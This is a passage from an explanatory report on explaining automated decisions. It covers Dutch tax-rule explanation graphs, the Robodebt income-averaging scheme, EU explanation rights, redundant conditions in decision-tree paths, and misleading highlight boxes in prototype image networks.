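Bouche-Pillon and colleagues have tested the system only as a proof of concept, and one of their published rules seems to prevent it from requesting a fact it needs. They read Article 10 as an exception to an unwritten default rule that prohibits any processing of sensitive data. If the officer forgets to say whether the processing is necessary, the exception fails but the default rule is still satisfied. The program requests missing facts only when no rule is satisfied, so it would report a prohibition without requesting the missing answer.

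The same error occurred with the abandoned baby, when the program treated an unknown fact as a false one. With sensitive data, wrongly forbidding a transfer may be safer than wrongly allowing it, but the officer would read that the law forbids the transfer when the actual problem is a blank field on the form. A third answer, "not stated", would prevent this if the program carried it up the tree. Rulemapping could use it too. For the potato post, an unanswered question about the target would not change the result, because the "no" on public peace already decides the case. If the public-peace question were unanswered instead, the map would show that the result depends on it.

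## Tax and benefit decisions: explaining rules that may themselves be wrong

Tax and benefit agencies apply the same rules to very large numbers of people, often without an official reviewing each case. One faulty rule can produce thousands of faulty decisions, and an accurate explanation of each decision would repeat the fault. The Dutch tax authority has a method for explaining tax bills whose legal basis is rarely in doubt. But in Australia, a program demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people on a basis that turned out to be unlawful.

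### Tax rules in near-ordinary Dutch

The Dutch Tax and Customs Administration builds decision programs with a tool called ALEF, short for Agile Law Execution Factory. The agency's experts write the rules in RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch that a computer can execute. According to *Managing Administrative Law Cases using an Adaptable Model-driven Norm-enforcing Tool* (2025), the agency developed the language to keep up with frequent changes in tax law. Unlike MYCIN's code, which the program translated into English for the reader, RegelSpraak is readable as written, so a lawyer can check the same sentence that the computer runs.

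The 2025 paper describes RegelSpraak as easy for non-experts to understand because it resembles Dutch. That is plausible for a single rule, but a reader can understand every sentence and still not see how dozens of rules combined to produce a bill. Three employees of the tax administration and a researcher at Utrecht University proposed a way to show this. Zuurmond, Borg and colleagues (2023), in *Human-centred explanation of rule-based decision-making systems in the legal domain*, started from the three models that make up an ALEF program:

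- The object model contains the people and things that the law concerns, with their attributes.
- The rule model contains the rules and their dependencies.
- The service model contains the inputs that the program receives and the outputs it returns.

The same variables, such as a payment date, appear in all three. The method loads the models into Neo4j, a graph database, which stores items as nodes and the relations between them as links. It then simplifies the result into a graph organised by legal concepts, such as legal subjects, conditions and derivation rules. To explain a decision about one person, the software fills this graph with that person's values.

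A Rulemap puts the whole statute in front of the reader. Here the user picks a question, and the database returns the relevant part of the graph as text, a table or a drawing. Zuurmond and colleagues distinguish ten types of question. These four concern a particular decision:

| Question | What the answer gives | Can the method answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| What? | The decisions made and the data used | Yes |
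| Why? | The rules and conditions behind the decision | Yes |
| What if? | The decision that would follow if an input changed | No |
| Why not? | The reason a different decision did not follow | No |

### A taxpayer asks about interest

The paper's scenario concerns interest on late tax payments. A taxpayer asks why they have to pay it, and a member of the legal support staff asks the system. The answer gives the rule that applied (the taxpayer paid too late) with a link to the law. It also lists the conditions that the facts satisfied, which are that the required payment specification was made on a certain date and that at least one payment was overdue. A graph connects the rule and the conditions to the conclusion, and a longer version traces the path from the input data. The employee then explains the decision to the taxpayer, who never has to look at the graph.

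Suppose the taxpayer owed €3,000 and paid six months late, so that at 4% a year the interest is €60. If the taxpayer replies that the money arrived after three months, the employee can see which date to check. But the graph can't work out that the interest would then be €30, because it stores the results of the calculation and doesn't perform it. This sum is easy to do by hand, but few people could do it for a bill that depends on many interacting rules. Zuurmond and colleagues left the questions the graph can't answer to future work, which might connect it to the live tax program.

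A person adds the links to the law while building the model, so the links are only as reliable as that person. They show the reader where to find the statute, but the software doesn't compare the statute with the rule.

Experts who build the models can also use the method to check whether the program uses every element (a path check) and whether every variable receives a value (an assignment check). In one example, an expert asks whether the program can create all its outputs and learns that it can't derive the start and end dates of the interest period. The method can't perform a third check, for contradictions within a rule, because the graph can't compare two conditions. All three checks look for faults inside the program, so a rule that charged interest from the wrong day could pass them all.

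Zuurmond and colleagues implemented the method for the administration's tax-interest program and published the code. They report no test with support staff or taxpayers, so it isn't known whether the answers make conversations clearer.

RegelSpraak is designed for calculations. The 2025 paper contrasts it with eFLINT, a language that can also describe powers, rights and duties. Zuurmond and colleagues note that ALEF's models also leave out some legal concepts, including the delegation of powers. Their display can therefore show how the program calculated €60, but not whether the agency had the power to charge it. Few people would ask that about ordinary tax interest, but it was the most important question about the Australian debts.

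### Robodebt: half a year's pay spread over a whole year

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover benefits that it believed it had overpaid. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a judgment approving the settlement of a class action, sets out how it worked:

1. The program took a person's earnings from tax records and spread them evenly over the fortnights under review.
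2. It compared the averaged figure with the income that the person had reported for each fortnight.
3. If the comparison indicated an overpayment, it sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update their income.
4. If the person sent too little information to explain the difference, it assumed that the averaged figure was correct and demanded repayment.

Suppose Leah earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a tax year. She then lost her job, claimed unemployment benefit for the other 13 and truthfully reported no income. Her tax record gives a single total for the year.

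| | Each of the first 13 fortnights | Each of the last 13 fortnights | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Leah earned | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| What the program assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 |
| What Leah reported while on benefit | No claim | A$0 | |

The program's yearly total matches the tax record, so comparing the two would reveal no mistake. The averaged figure is too low for the months Leah worked, but she claimed nothing then, so that error can't help her. It is too high for the months she was unemployed, which are the only months the program compares.

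Suppose the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. With an income of A$1,000, Leah would lose A$450 and be entitled to only A$150. The program therefore calculates that the government overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her for A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

Many benefit recipients are in Leah's position. The policy researcher Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for a later public inquiry, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that averaging suits students particularly badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Averaging would make a student who works full time over the summer and studies for the rest of the year appear to have a steady wage.

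The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. During the class action, it admitted it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied on averaged tax data. It promised refunds and agreed to pay a further A$112 million, including legal costs. Justice Murphy called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration".

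### A true display of an unlawful debt

A display of Leah's path might show five boxes: annual income of A$26,000, divided by 26, A$1,000 a fortnight, reported income of A$0, and debt of A$5,850. The display would show exactly how the system calculated the debt, but the calculation would be wrong because Leah had no income in those fortnights and the law applied the income test to each fortnight separately.

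Robodebt's fault is harder to see than the mistyped income limit in the heating-grant example, because the starting figure is true and the arithmetic is correct. Dividing by 26 adds the assumption that Leah earned the same amount in every fortnight, though it looks like a simple conversion. In a document from Victoria Legal Aid, the applicant in a test case described such a debt as resting on a speculative judgment, since income over a year showed only some chance that the person had been entitled to less in particular fortnights.

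A debt decision can also be legally invalid when the amount is correct. Suppose that Omar earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the same year but told the benefit office that he earned nothing in the last 13. His tax record also gives A$26,000, so every box in his display would match Leah's, but his averaged figure is correct and he was overpaid. The debt decision would still be invalid if the government relied on the tax record alone, because under the Federal Court's declarations, averaging could not support a debt without other evidence, such as evidence that the person was likely to have earned at a constant rate. If the government also had payslips showing that Omar's pay was steady, it could validly claim the same A$5,850.

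The five boxes therefore look the same for a false debt, a true debt without proper evidence and a true debt with it. The evidence for the averaging step distinguishes these cases, but the program's calculation didn't use that evidence. A better display would give the step its own box, with one line for the evidence and another for the legal source. For Leah, both lines would be blank. The Dutch method lets modellers attach a legal source to each rule. But a careless modeller could attach the section on income tests to the averaging rule, which would make the rule look better founded than it was.

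Asking for payslips did not entirely solve the problem. Class members often struggled to obtain payslips, employers' statements and bank records that were several years old. Centrelink, the benefits office, also used a separate method called income apportionment when someone's pay periods didn't match the fortnights for which they reported income. According to the University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025), this could assign earnings to days and fortnights when the person hadn't worked. For example, if someone earned A$700 in the first week of a two-week pay period and a new reporting fortnight began in the second week, splitting the pay evenly would assign A$350 to the new fortnight, even if they did no work in it. Centrelink stopped using the method in 2020, and the Commonwealth ombudsman found it unlawful in 2023.

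### Why neither a formula nor a vague summary is enough

European data-protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in February 2025 (C-203/22). In that case, an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good, so knowing it would not have told her why she was refused.

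According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), whoever is responsible for the processing must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data the system used, and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it isn't a concise and intelligible explanation. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

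Leah's debt falls outside European law, but it makes a good test of this standard. In symbols, the program calculates

debt = Σ [*b*(*r*ₜ) − *b*(*I*/26)],

where *I* is her annual income, *r*ₜ is the income she reported for fortnight *t*, and *b*(*x*) is the benefit payable on a fortnightly income of *x*. The sum covers the 13 fortnights in which she claimed. This formula is complete, and a programmer could reproduce the A$5,850 from it. To find the fault, however, Leah would have to notice that *I*/26 has no *t* in it, which means that the program gives her the same earnings in every fortnight.

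A vague summary, such as "Your tax records differ from the income you reported", is easy to read but leaves out the averaging, so Leah might well conclude that she had filled in a form incorrectly. The first Robodebt letter similarly told people that the tax office's information differed from what they had told Centrelink.

An explanation that meets the standard could be nearly as short: "We divided your yearly income of A$26,000 by 26 and assumed you earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 for which you reported no income. If you show us you earned nothing in those fortnights, you will owe nothing." Leah can see that the assumption is false and what she needs to prove.

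The choice of alternative matters as much as the wording. The program could also tell Leah that she would owe nothing if she had earned A$2,600 or less that year, because that averages A$100 a fortnight. This accurately describes how the program would treat different earnings, but it directs her attention to her total earnings, which were never in dispute. Alternatives generated from a faulty rule repeat its error. The Dutch method currently avoids this risk only because it can't answer "what if" questions, although the Court singled out such answers as potentially useful.

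The words "actually applied" also seem to rule out a reconstructed explanation of the kind Wick and Thompson proposed, at least as a replacement for the real procedure. If an agency defended Leah's debt with evidence the program had never considered, it would be describing a different decision.

### Article 86 and its uncertain start

The EU's AI Act adds a second right, in Article 86. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide, this right applies when a high-risk AI system plays a role in a decision that has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The person can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The system's supplier must give the organisation the information it needs to explain this.

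The guide gives 2 August 2026 as the date the right begins to apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers an amending law that later postponed parts of the Act. The amended Article 113, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions, so on that wording the right already applies.

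However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include access to essential services, those rules apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. One reading is that nobody can use the right until then, because no system yet officially counts as high-risk. Another is that Annex III already identifies the systems and the delay affects only the duties of those who supply and use them. Article 113 doesn't resolve this, so a claimant who invoked Article 86 today could face a dispute over whether it applies yet.

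Many rule-based systems may fall outside the Act. Recital 12 indicates that the definition of an AI system should not cover systems that only execute rules written by people. That would exclude a simple benefit calculator and probably Robodebt. The data-protection right depends on whether the decision was automated, not on whether the program counts as AI, so it is more likely to help people who want an explanation of a tax or benefit decision.

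### What these rights leave open for rule displays

Neither right requires the explanation to take a particular form. An agency could use a chart, a letter or a conversation with support staff, provided the result is intelligible. The Court's press release doesn't say whether an agency must check that people understand the explanation, or how it should do so. It is also unclear how much of a long path the person needs. The "main elements" of Leah's decision should include the averaging, but an agency that regarded it as routine arithmetic might leave it out in good faith.

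Someone also has to check that the explanation is true. The headnote of the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) lists verifying the accuracy of the information among the issues in the case. If a company claims the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the person affected may see. That person may then have to rely on someone else to compare the explanation with the program. A public agency has less reason for secrecy, and rules written in a language like RegelSpraak would make the comparison easier.

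Most importantly for Leah, an agency could fully meet a duty to describe the procedure it actually applied by faithfully describing an unlawful rule. The Court does expect the explanation to help the person challenge the decision, which is a good argument for including the legal source of each rule and the evidence for each assumption. It remains unsettled whether European law requires a rule display to include either.

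Even a successful challenge may correct only one decision. By the end of May 2017, Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaged tax data as a basis for a debt in about 29 decisions, yet the scheme continued for another two and a half years. The government neither followed those decisions nor appealed them to a court that could have settled the question for everyone.

The public inquiry into the scheme therefore recommended more than giving individuals explanations. The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain their automated processes in plain language on their websites and give people a clear path to a review. It also recommended opening business rules and algorithms to independent experts, and having a public body monitor and audit automated decisions. Leah is the best person to say that she had no income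 from January to June, but an expert with access to the rules could find the averaging step without waiting for her to complain, and could ask what entitled the government to use it for anyone.

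## Decision trees: the path taken and the facts that mattered

Robodebt's faulty step was hard to spot because it looked like ordinary arithmetic. The path through a decision tree seems much easier to check. A decision tree asks one question at a time, and each answer leads to another question or to a decision. People can write a tree by hand, but software often learns it from past cases, choosing the questions and their order to reproduce the recorded outcomes. Either way, the path to a decision is a list of questions and answers. The statistician Leo Breiman gave trees an "A+" for interpretability.

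Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, dispute that grade. They show that a path can contain far more conditions than are needed to guarantee the decision, so an exact record of what the program did can still list facts that made no difference.

### A library fine and three questions

Suppose that three yes-or-no facts decide whether a library cancels a fine for a late book:

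- A: the borrower is a student.
- B: the library was closed on the day the book was due.
- C: the borrower has no earlier fines.

The library cancels the fine if B holds, or if A and C both hold. Its decision tree tests A, then B, and then C if the first two answers don't determine the outcome.

Ines is a student, the library was open, and she has had a fine before. Her answers are A yes, B no, C no, and the tree refuses her request after three tests. But the answers to B and C alone guarantee the refusal. Since the library was open, her request could succeed only if A and C were both true. C is false, so the library would refuse her whether or not she was a student.

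A letter that listed Ines's path would give three reasons: she is a student, the library was open, and she has an earlier fine. All three are true, and the program checked each one. She might still conclude that the library is stricter with students, although being a student is the one fact in her favour.

The tree would be better if it tested B first, because it could then cancel the fine after one question whenever the library had been closed. But this change wouldn't necessarily help Ines. The table compares her path with that of Paul, who is not a student and has no earlier fines. His book, like hers, was due on a day when the library was open.

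| Order of tests | Ines's path | Redundant for Ines | Paul's path | Redundant for Paul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A yes, B no, C no | A | A no, B no | None |
| B, A, C | B no, A yes, C no | A | B no, A no | None |
| B, C, A | B no, C no | None | B no, C yes, A no | C |

Testing B first and A second leaves Ines's redundant condition in place. Testing C second removes it, but then Paul's path has one.

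No tree for this rule can avoid the problem. The library refuses a request if A and B are both false, or if B and C are both false. A borrower with three "no" answers fits both descriptions, but a tree sends each borrower down only one path, so at least one refusal path needs an extra test to keep the two groups apart. Izza and colleagues prove more generally that a tree is free of redundancy only if no condition on any of its paths can be dropped without losing the guarantee. They argue that few trees are likely to meet this standard in practice.

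### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. "Minimal" means that every fact in the set is needed, although a different sufficient reason might contain fewer facts. A contrastive reason is a minimal set of facts that could alter the decision if they changed and the other facts stayed the same.

Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, calls these abductive and contrastive explanations and defines them formally. Let *v* be the facts of the actual case, *x* the facts of any possible case, and κ(*x*) the decision for *x*. A set of facts *S* guarantees the decision if

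for every *x*: if *x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ for all *i* in *S*, then κ(*x*) = κ(*v*).

A set *Y* can alter the decision if

there is an *x* with *x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ for all *i* outside *Y*, and κ(*x*) ≠ κ(*v*).

*S* is a sufficient reason, and *Y* a contrastive reason, if removing any fact from the set would make its condition fail.

The one sufficient reason for Ines's fine is that the answers to B and C are both no. Both answers are needed, because the library cancels the fine if it was closed or if the student has no earlier fines. B and C are also her two contrastive reasons, since changing either answer would cancel the fine, while changing A would not. If Ines thinks the library has made a mistake, she should check the opening hours and her record of fines, not her student status.

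Every sufficient reason shares at least one fact with every contrastive reason. If it shared none, changing the facts in the contrastive reason could alter a decision that the sufficient reason was supposed to guarantee.

The heating-grant claimant who cut her working hours and was refused again shows why a display may need both kinds of reason. Her income and her savings were each a sufficient reason for the first refusal, but the only contrastive reason was the two together. If the council had given her that reason, she would have known that a lower income alone would not get her the grant.

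Papers use these terms differently. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) uses "sufficient" and "contrastive" roughly as this report does, but *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses "sufficient reason" for absent facts that would have led to a different decision. In its example, if the temperature had been mild, the decision would not have been "beach".

### Removing the redundant conditions

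One of the methods that Izza and colleagues describe shortens a path by testing each condition in turn:

1. Start with all the conditions on the path.
2. Drop one of them, so that the fact may take any value.
3. Search the tree for a path to a different decision that is compatible with the remaining conditions.
4. If there is such a path, put the condition back. Otherwise leave it out.
5. Repeat this for every other condition.

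For Ines, the software first drops A and follows both branches at the student question. With B no and C no, both branches end in refusal, so it leaves A out. Dropping B opens a path to a cancelled fine through B yes, so it puts B back. Dropping C opens a path through A yes, B no, C yes, so it puts C back too. The result is B no, C no.

The number of steps grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree multiplied by the number of facts, so the method runs in polynomial time. Trying every combination of facts would soon become impractical. In the experiments, removing the redundancy took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for one learning tool and 0.29 seconds for another.

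Contrastive reasons are also quick to find. The software checks each path to the other decision and lists the conditions that conflict with the facts. Three paths in the first library tree lead to a cancelled fine. For Ines, they would require changing B, changing C, or changing both A and B. The software discards the last option because changing B alone is enough.

The shortening method finds a reason from which no fact can be dropped, but it may not be the reason with the fewest facts. *ExplAIner* (2026) constructs trees in which a decision has exactly two sufficient reasons, one consisting of the first *n* facts and the other of the remaining *p*. If *n* is 3 and *p* is 30, and the software starts by dropping one of the first three facts, it has to keep all 30 of the others. Finding the shortest reason is much harder, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it.

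### How often paths contain redundant conditions

The longest redundant paths come from lists of alternatives, which are common in law. Suppose a benefit is payable on any one of 12 grounds. A tree has to test them one at a time, so someone who qualifies only on the last ground gets a path with 11 failures and one success, even though the success alone guarantees payment. Izza and colleagues prove that this happens in any order of testing, even in the smallest possible tree, and that the number of redundant conditions grows with the number of grounds. An and/or graph like the one for the British Nationality Act avoids this problem because it can show the satisfied alternative without presenting the others as steps towards it.

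Izza and colleagues first examined 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and research papers to see how common redundancy is. Every tree had at least one redundant path, and between 11% and 80% of each tree's paths were redundant. The small size of some trees partly explains this result. Eight had only three paths, and a three-path tree that uses two different yes-or-no questions to choose between two decisions always has a redundant path. The decision that follows directly from the first question can also be reached through the second, and the answer to the second then guarantees that decision whatever the answer to the first.

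They then trained trees on public datasets with Interpretable AI, a learning tool designed to produce trees that people can understand, and ITI, an older learning tool. They limited the Interpretable AI trees to six tests per path.

| | Interpretable AI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of paths with a redundant condition | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Average share of possible cases on those paths | 20.1% | 37.7% |

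The second row counts possible combinations of facts. Real people may be concentrated on a few paths, so the row doesn't show how many of them would receive a redundant explanation. The original paper lists 30 trees made with Interpretable AI, and three of them have no redundant path. Izza and colleagues therefore overstate the result in a shorter version published in 2023, where they write that trees from well-known learning tools show redundancy "without exception".

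Paths in deeper trees had more tests that could be removed. In a tree trained on thyroid data, one path had 40 tests, but five or six facts were enough to guarantee its result. Repeated tests probably account for part of this difference, because ITI trees can test the same fact several times on one path.

Some newer tools search for optimal sparse trees, which offer the best balance between accuracy and size. Even in these trees, a path can include tests that aren't needed to explain the result. In four such trees from earlier publications, between 55% and 75% of paths contained redundant tests. One of these trees classifies tic-tac-toe boards, and one of its paths checks five squares for an X. Having an X in both the top-right and bottom-right squares guarantees the result, so the other three tests are redundant.

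A shorter reason can also expose a mistake. The 2023 version applies the method to a published tree for diagnosing meningococcal disease, a severe form of meningitis. One path tests the patient's age, three symptoms (including a stiff neck) and a variable called "zone". Yet the tree gives this diagnosis to any patient over five in zone 0, whatever their symptoms. The full path makes this harder to see because it lists the symptom results as if the diagnosis depended on them.

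In a published decision tree for heart disease, the longest paths have 19 tests. Izza and colleagues checked one of these paths by hand and found that at least 10 of its tests were redundant, so a doctor would need to consider at most nine.

### Does redundancy make trees uninterpretable?

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not be called interpretable if interpretability means having succinct explanations. Someone who defines it as being able to follow every step the program took can accept all their results and still call the library's tree interpretable. But their evidence refutes the assumption that a path is always a concise statement of what mattered.

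State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, instead treat the path as the explanation. They consider trees transparent and intelligible unless the trees are large. One of their examples is a tree that predicts whether a cup of water is liquid by adding the room temperature to the extra warmth from a heater and checking that the total is between 0 and 100 degrees. If the room is at −10 degrees and the heater adds 20, the path gives this general rule. A sufficient reason made up of exact values would give only those two figures, which is correct but much less informative.

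Izza and colleagues partly avoid this weakness by keeping the ranges that appear on the path. For one person in a tree that predicts reoffending, their explanation is "two or three prior offences and an age of at most 25" rather than the person's exact numbers. The range for prior offences is still narrower than necessary, because two or more would give the same result. They leave widening it to future work.

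The path also matters because it records what the program actually did. Suppose fact A in the library's tree were the borrower's nationality. Ines's sufficient reason would leave it out, since it did not affect her result, but the program would still have looked it up and used it to choose a branch. An auditor checking for unlawful use of personal data would need to know that, and a court asking for the procedure "actually applied" might want to know it too.

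Sufficient reasons cannot supply this record, because they depend only on which decision follows from which facts. The three library trees always reach the same decision, so Ines gets the same sufficient reason from each, even though their questions come in different orders. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, call such trees predictively equivalent and show that software can check for this equivalence in polynomial time. An earlier method by McTavish and colleagues first reduced each tree to a shortest logical formula, which can take exponential time.

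If the tree is a surrogate, a sufficient reason guarantees only the surrogate's output, so State and colleagues assume that any surrogate they examine is a close match for the original model.

### One decision with several sufficient reasons

A decision may have more than one sufficient reason, so the designer has to choose which to display. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) gives the example of Susan, who receives a "yes" from a tree that tests age, blood type and weight. Being 55 or older with blood type A is one sufficient reason, and being 55 or older and overweight is another. A display that gave only the first would be correct, but Susan might wrongly think a different blood type would have changed the answer.

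Her contrastive reasons show that changing her age alone could change the decision, but changing her blood type or weight could do so only if both changed.

In one of the ITI trees, a path with 10 tests had 39 minimal explanations. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) presents a method that can list all the sufficient reasons for a decision, but few people would read 39 of them. The list of contrastive reasons is easier to keep short, because each path to a different decision contributes at most one reason.

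Some sufficient reasons also include facts that the program never checked. Suppose a borrower answers "no" to all three library questions. The first tree stops after A no and B no, but B no and C no would also guarantee the refusal. Izza and colleagues exclude such reasons when they explain a path, because they want to explain the conditions that the tree tested. But the unchecked fact matters to a borrower deciding what to dispute, because proving that she is a student would not help her if she also has an earlier fine.

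A display could draw the full path and highlight a sufficient set of conditions on it. Ines would then see all three tests, with B no and C no in a stronger colour. She would also need a caption explaining that the pale condition was tested but did not affect the result.

### Whether a shorter explanation is a clearer one

In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) tested shortened explanations with readers. Participants studied two examples each of a type of flower, mushroom and cactus, with a written explanation of why each example belonged to its category. They then classified six new specimens of each kind without explanations.

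Saribatur and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read the full explanations, and another read them without the irrelevant details. A third read explanations that grouped details with the same effect, so that "water" as a flower's habitat became "water or mud". The fourth read explanations with both changes.

Removing details made people answer faster, and grouping details made their answers more accurate. "Water or mud" is longer than "water", but it shows the reader that another habitat would have given the same result. This helps readers judge a new case, and a minimal list of one specimen's facts leaves it out.

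The experiment does not directly test the method Izza and colleagues propose. Its explanations came from logic programs, not decision trees, and participants were learning to classify plants and mushrooms, not trying to understand a decision about themselves. "Irrelevant" also had a weaker meaning. In one illustration, Saribatur and colleagues remove the condition that a flower has spiky leaves because every flower in the set has them. The full rule still requires spiky leaves, so the shortened explanation would mislead a reader who saw a flower without them. Ines, by contrast, would be refused whether or not she was a student.

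## Prototype networks: when "this looks like that" misleads

Every test in the library's decision tree concerns a fact that somebody can state, such as whether the borrower is a student. A photograph provides only coloured pixels, which image-recognition programs usually pass through a neural network, a long series of calculations whose intermediate results mean nothing to most readers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a form of case-based reasoning into such a network. Their ProtoPNet (short for prototypical part network) identifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of the photographs it was trained on, and shows the matching parts side by side.

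Chen and colleagues call the learned parts prototypes. HYPO compared cases that people had already described in legal terms, but ProtoPNet learns both what to compare and how to measure similarity, without anyone writing down what makes one wing resemble another.

### From pixels to points

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species. It classifies a new photograph in four steps:

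1. It resizes the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through the layers of the network. The result is a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each containing a list of numbers called a feature vector.
2. It measures the distance between each of these 49 vectors and each prototype, which is a vector of the same length. There are 10 prototypes per species, so 2,000 in all.
3. It converts the distances into similarity scores and keeps only the highest of the 49 scores for each prototype.
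4. It multiplies these scores by learned weights and adds them up for each species. The species with the highest total wins.

If *d* is the distance between a vector and a prototype, the similarity score is

log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε)),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With ε at 0.0001, a distance of 0.1 scores about 4.6 and a distance of 1 scores about 0.7, so one close match counts for more than several loose ones.

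In one example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 against a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 against a prototype of its wing. If both weights are 1, the two matches add 10.891 points to the species' total.

Late in training, the software replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a real photograph of the same species, so the display can show a photograph for every prototype. ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same networks without prototypes.

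### Drawing the box

The four steps produce only a species, so the software makes a picture separately. It enlarges the prototype's 7 by 7 grid of similarity scores to the size of the photograph, smoothing the values between cells, and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the highest 5% of values. It does the same with the training photograph the prototype comes from, then shows the user the two boxed areas with their score.

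Chen and colleagues write that their network uses its explanations during classification rather than creating them afterwards. This is true of the scores and weights but not of the boxes. Step 3 keeps the highest score wherever it occurs in the grid, so shuffling the 49 vectors would move the boxes without changing any species' total or the decision.

The drawing method assumes that each cell describes the patch of the photograph in the same position. But each layer calculates a cell from several neighbouring cells in the layer below, so the cell depends on a wider area of the photograph, called its receptive field. If each layer combines three cells across, the receptive field is 3 pixels wide after one layer, 5 after two and 7 after three. Networks also shrink the image between layers, which makes the receptive field grow much faster.

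Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, examined the networks behind ProtoPNet and its successors. In most of them, the average receptive field covered the whole photograph, and the smallest average was about 70% of it. A score shown with a box around the bird's head can therefore also depend on its tail and the branch it sits on. The box can also mislead when two distant cells have nearly equal scores, because the rectangle then has to stretch across everything between them.

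### ProtoTree's path of pictures

Few people would check 2,000 comparisons to understand one decision. In *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) arranged the prototypes in a decision tree called ProtoTree. Each test checks whether a prototype appears in the photograph, and the display shows the path as a row of pictures. For example, the tree classifies a bird with a red chest and a black wing but no black stripe near the eye as a scarlet tanager.

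ProtoTree's tree for 200 species needs only about 202 prototypes, and a path through it has about eight tests on average and never more than nine. The tree was 82.2% accurate, compared with 79.2% for ProtoPNet, but ProtoTree had the advantage of a larger network already trained on photographs of plants and animals.

Unlike the library's tree, ProtoTree sends each photograph down both branches at every test. The branch for "present" gets a weight of *e*⁻ᵈ, where *d* is again the distance to the prototype, and the branch for "absent" gets the rest. Suppose the weights along the heaviest path are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product gives the species at the end of that path a weight of about 0.65, and the other paths share the remaining 0.35. A display of only the heaviest path would leave out about a third of the total weight.

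This matters little, because when Nauta and colleagues made the program use only the heaviest path, it gave the same answer as the full tree for 99.9% of the test photographs. A designer can therefore run the tree this way, so that the displayed path is the whole decision, though that path may still contain redundant tests.

The pictures along the path are less reliable. ProtoTree draws its boxes by enlarging the grid in a similar way, and some of them show background. One prototype seemed to separate gray catbirds from black terns by a green leaf, since the training photographs usually show terns against sky or water. Nauta and colleagues took this as evidence that ProtoTree can reveal biases it has learned. They may be right, but the box could also show a leaf because it was drawn in the wrong place.

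### Boxes that miss the bird

In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested how often that happens. They masked the pixels that a display marked as most important, in small steps up to 2% of the photograph, and measured the similarity score again after each step. If the display marks the right pixels, the score should fall sharply.

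For ProtoTree's bird photographs, the score hardly changed, averaging 98% of its original value for the prototypes and 95% for the new photographs over the whole range of masking. Boxes on ProtoPNet's photographs did better, with the score for one version averaging 39% for the prototypes and 71% for the new photographs. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest that cropping helped, because ProtoPNet's photographs contained little except the bird, so even a badly placed box was likely to hit it.

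They also tried two methods that trace a score back through the network to the pixels. Smoothgrads measures how strongly the score reacts to small changes in each pixel, averaged over several noisy copies of the photograph. Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP) divides the score among the cells that contributed to it, layer by layer, back to the pixels. The table gives the share of marked areas that seemed to show only background, meaning that less than 5% of their pixels were on the bird.

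| Network | Prototypes, enlarged grid | Prototypes, PRP | New photographs, enlarged grid | New photographs, PRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree (ResNet50) | 35.4% | 0.5% | 51.9% | 0.5% |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet50) | 2.0% | 1.3% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| ProtoPNet (VGG19) | 15.4% | 10.0% | 23.3% | 16.6% |

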